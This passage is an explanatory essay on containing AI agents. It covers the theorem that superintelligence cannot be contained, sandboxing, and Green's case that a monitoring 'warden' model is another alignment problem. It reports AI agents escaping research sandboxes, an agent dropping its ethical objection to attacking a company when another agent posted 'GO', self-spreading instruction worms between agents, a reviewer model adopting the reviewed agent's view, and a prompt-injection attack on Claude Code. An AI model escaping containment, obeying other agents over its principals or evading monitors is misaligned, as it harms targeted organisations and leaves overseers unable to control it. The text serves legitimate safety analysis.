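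In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (CSER, 2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge explained that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

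An example from Alfonseca and colleagues' own paper illustrates this. A "busy beaver" is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. In the 2016 version of the paper, they noted that about 40 machines with five states probably ran forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, though no general method can identify busy beavers of every size.

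CSER also suggests building AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This would work for some systems, but it would hardly work for a coding agent, whose job includes running whatever code a project contains.

A sandbox avoids the problem in another way, because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. If a sandbox has no network connection, the program in step 2 can't send anything out over the network, whether or not T ever stops. The operator can also end every run after ten minutes without knowing how long it would have continued. These limits block harmless programs too, so they fail the paper's definition of containment, which requires letting harmless actions go ahead. They are still useful. (Schneider's enforceable policies accept a similar cost.)

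The theorem therefore rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows a checker that is sometimes wrong or a limit that errs on the side of refusal. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

The proof doesn't involve strategy, so it applies to a spreadsheet macro as much as to an AI agent and can't explain why agents would be harder to contain than other software. The 2016 version includes a more relevant remark, that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, yet are confident for all practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. It isn't obvious whether this "practical safety" extends to a superintelligent system, because machine learning makes it harder to assume how the system will eventually behave.

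### Green's examination of sandboxing

Green describes two camps in the debate after the 2026 incidents. Security specialists think the laboratories just need better infrastructure and a security team with the authority to overrule researchers. Alignment researchers, who try to make models' aims match people's, reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent will get past any sandbox, so the only solution is to build agents that don't try to escape.

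Green agrees with the security specialists about the laboratories' record. The laboratories haven't done containment properly, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem comes from the models and how much from bad infrastructure. Green traces part of the failure to OpenAI's organisation. The chief information security officer's team handled product security, but the escapes happened in research. Green believes no security team there had clear authority over training and test runs. OpenAI announced Control Room and other safeguards after the essay was published.

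Green doesn't think better sandboxes will be enough, however, because useful agents need information from outside the sandbox. The essay compares a sandboxed agent to a prisoner behind walls whose front gate stays open to visitors and packages all day. The sandbox still helps by forcing all traffic through one point, but security then depends on inspecting that traffic. Agents produce far too much data for people to read, so another model has to inspect it, and cost will probably make that model less capable than the agent it guards.

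Green concludes that a sandbox with a warden is another version of the alignment problem, since it works only if people can build a model they trust. Some evidence supports this concern. When METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. A warden can also fail because it lacks information. Willison describes an attack on Claude Code by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which auto mode allowed malicious code to start. In a few runs, Claude detected the problem and tried to stop the code, but auto mode blocked the command.

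The comparison with alignment goes slightly too far. A warden has a narrower job than the agent and can have information the agent lacks, such as records from other runs. Fixed rules can also do some of the work. A proxy that blocks all uploads doesn't have to evaluate the agent's reasons, so a cleverer agent can't get an upload through by giving better ones. A less capable warden may also be easier to test, because it is less likely to recognise the test. Green's point is strongest for output that has to be let through and that no fixed rule can judge, such as an edit to auth.ts.

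Green worries most about agents that are too obedient, which isn't strategic behaviour as defined above. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent had decided that attacking the company was "clearly unethical", but reversed its decision when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If agents follow each other's messages this readily, a malicious instruction could spread as a worm, with each agent passing it to the next through email and shared documents. Chhabra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which every agent tested was vulnerable to attacks that exploited its trust in other agents. OpenAI has shown that models can pass on self-replicating instructions, though Green knew of no case outside research.

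Green expects such a worm eventually to affect even well-designed products such as Muse, Meta's personal agent. Muse runs in a container without direct access to the user's credentials. Classifiers outside the container evaluate its actions, and a component with fixed rules makes the final decision. These measures don't isolate Muse from the messages it has to read. An operator could stop a worm by never letting an agent send anything after it has read a stranger's message, but a personal agent under that rule couldn't answer its owner's email.
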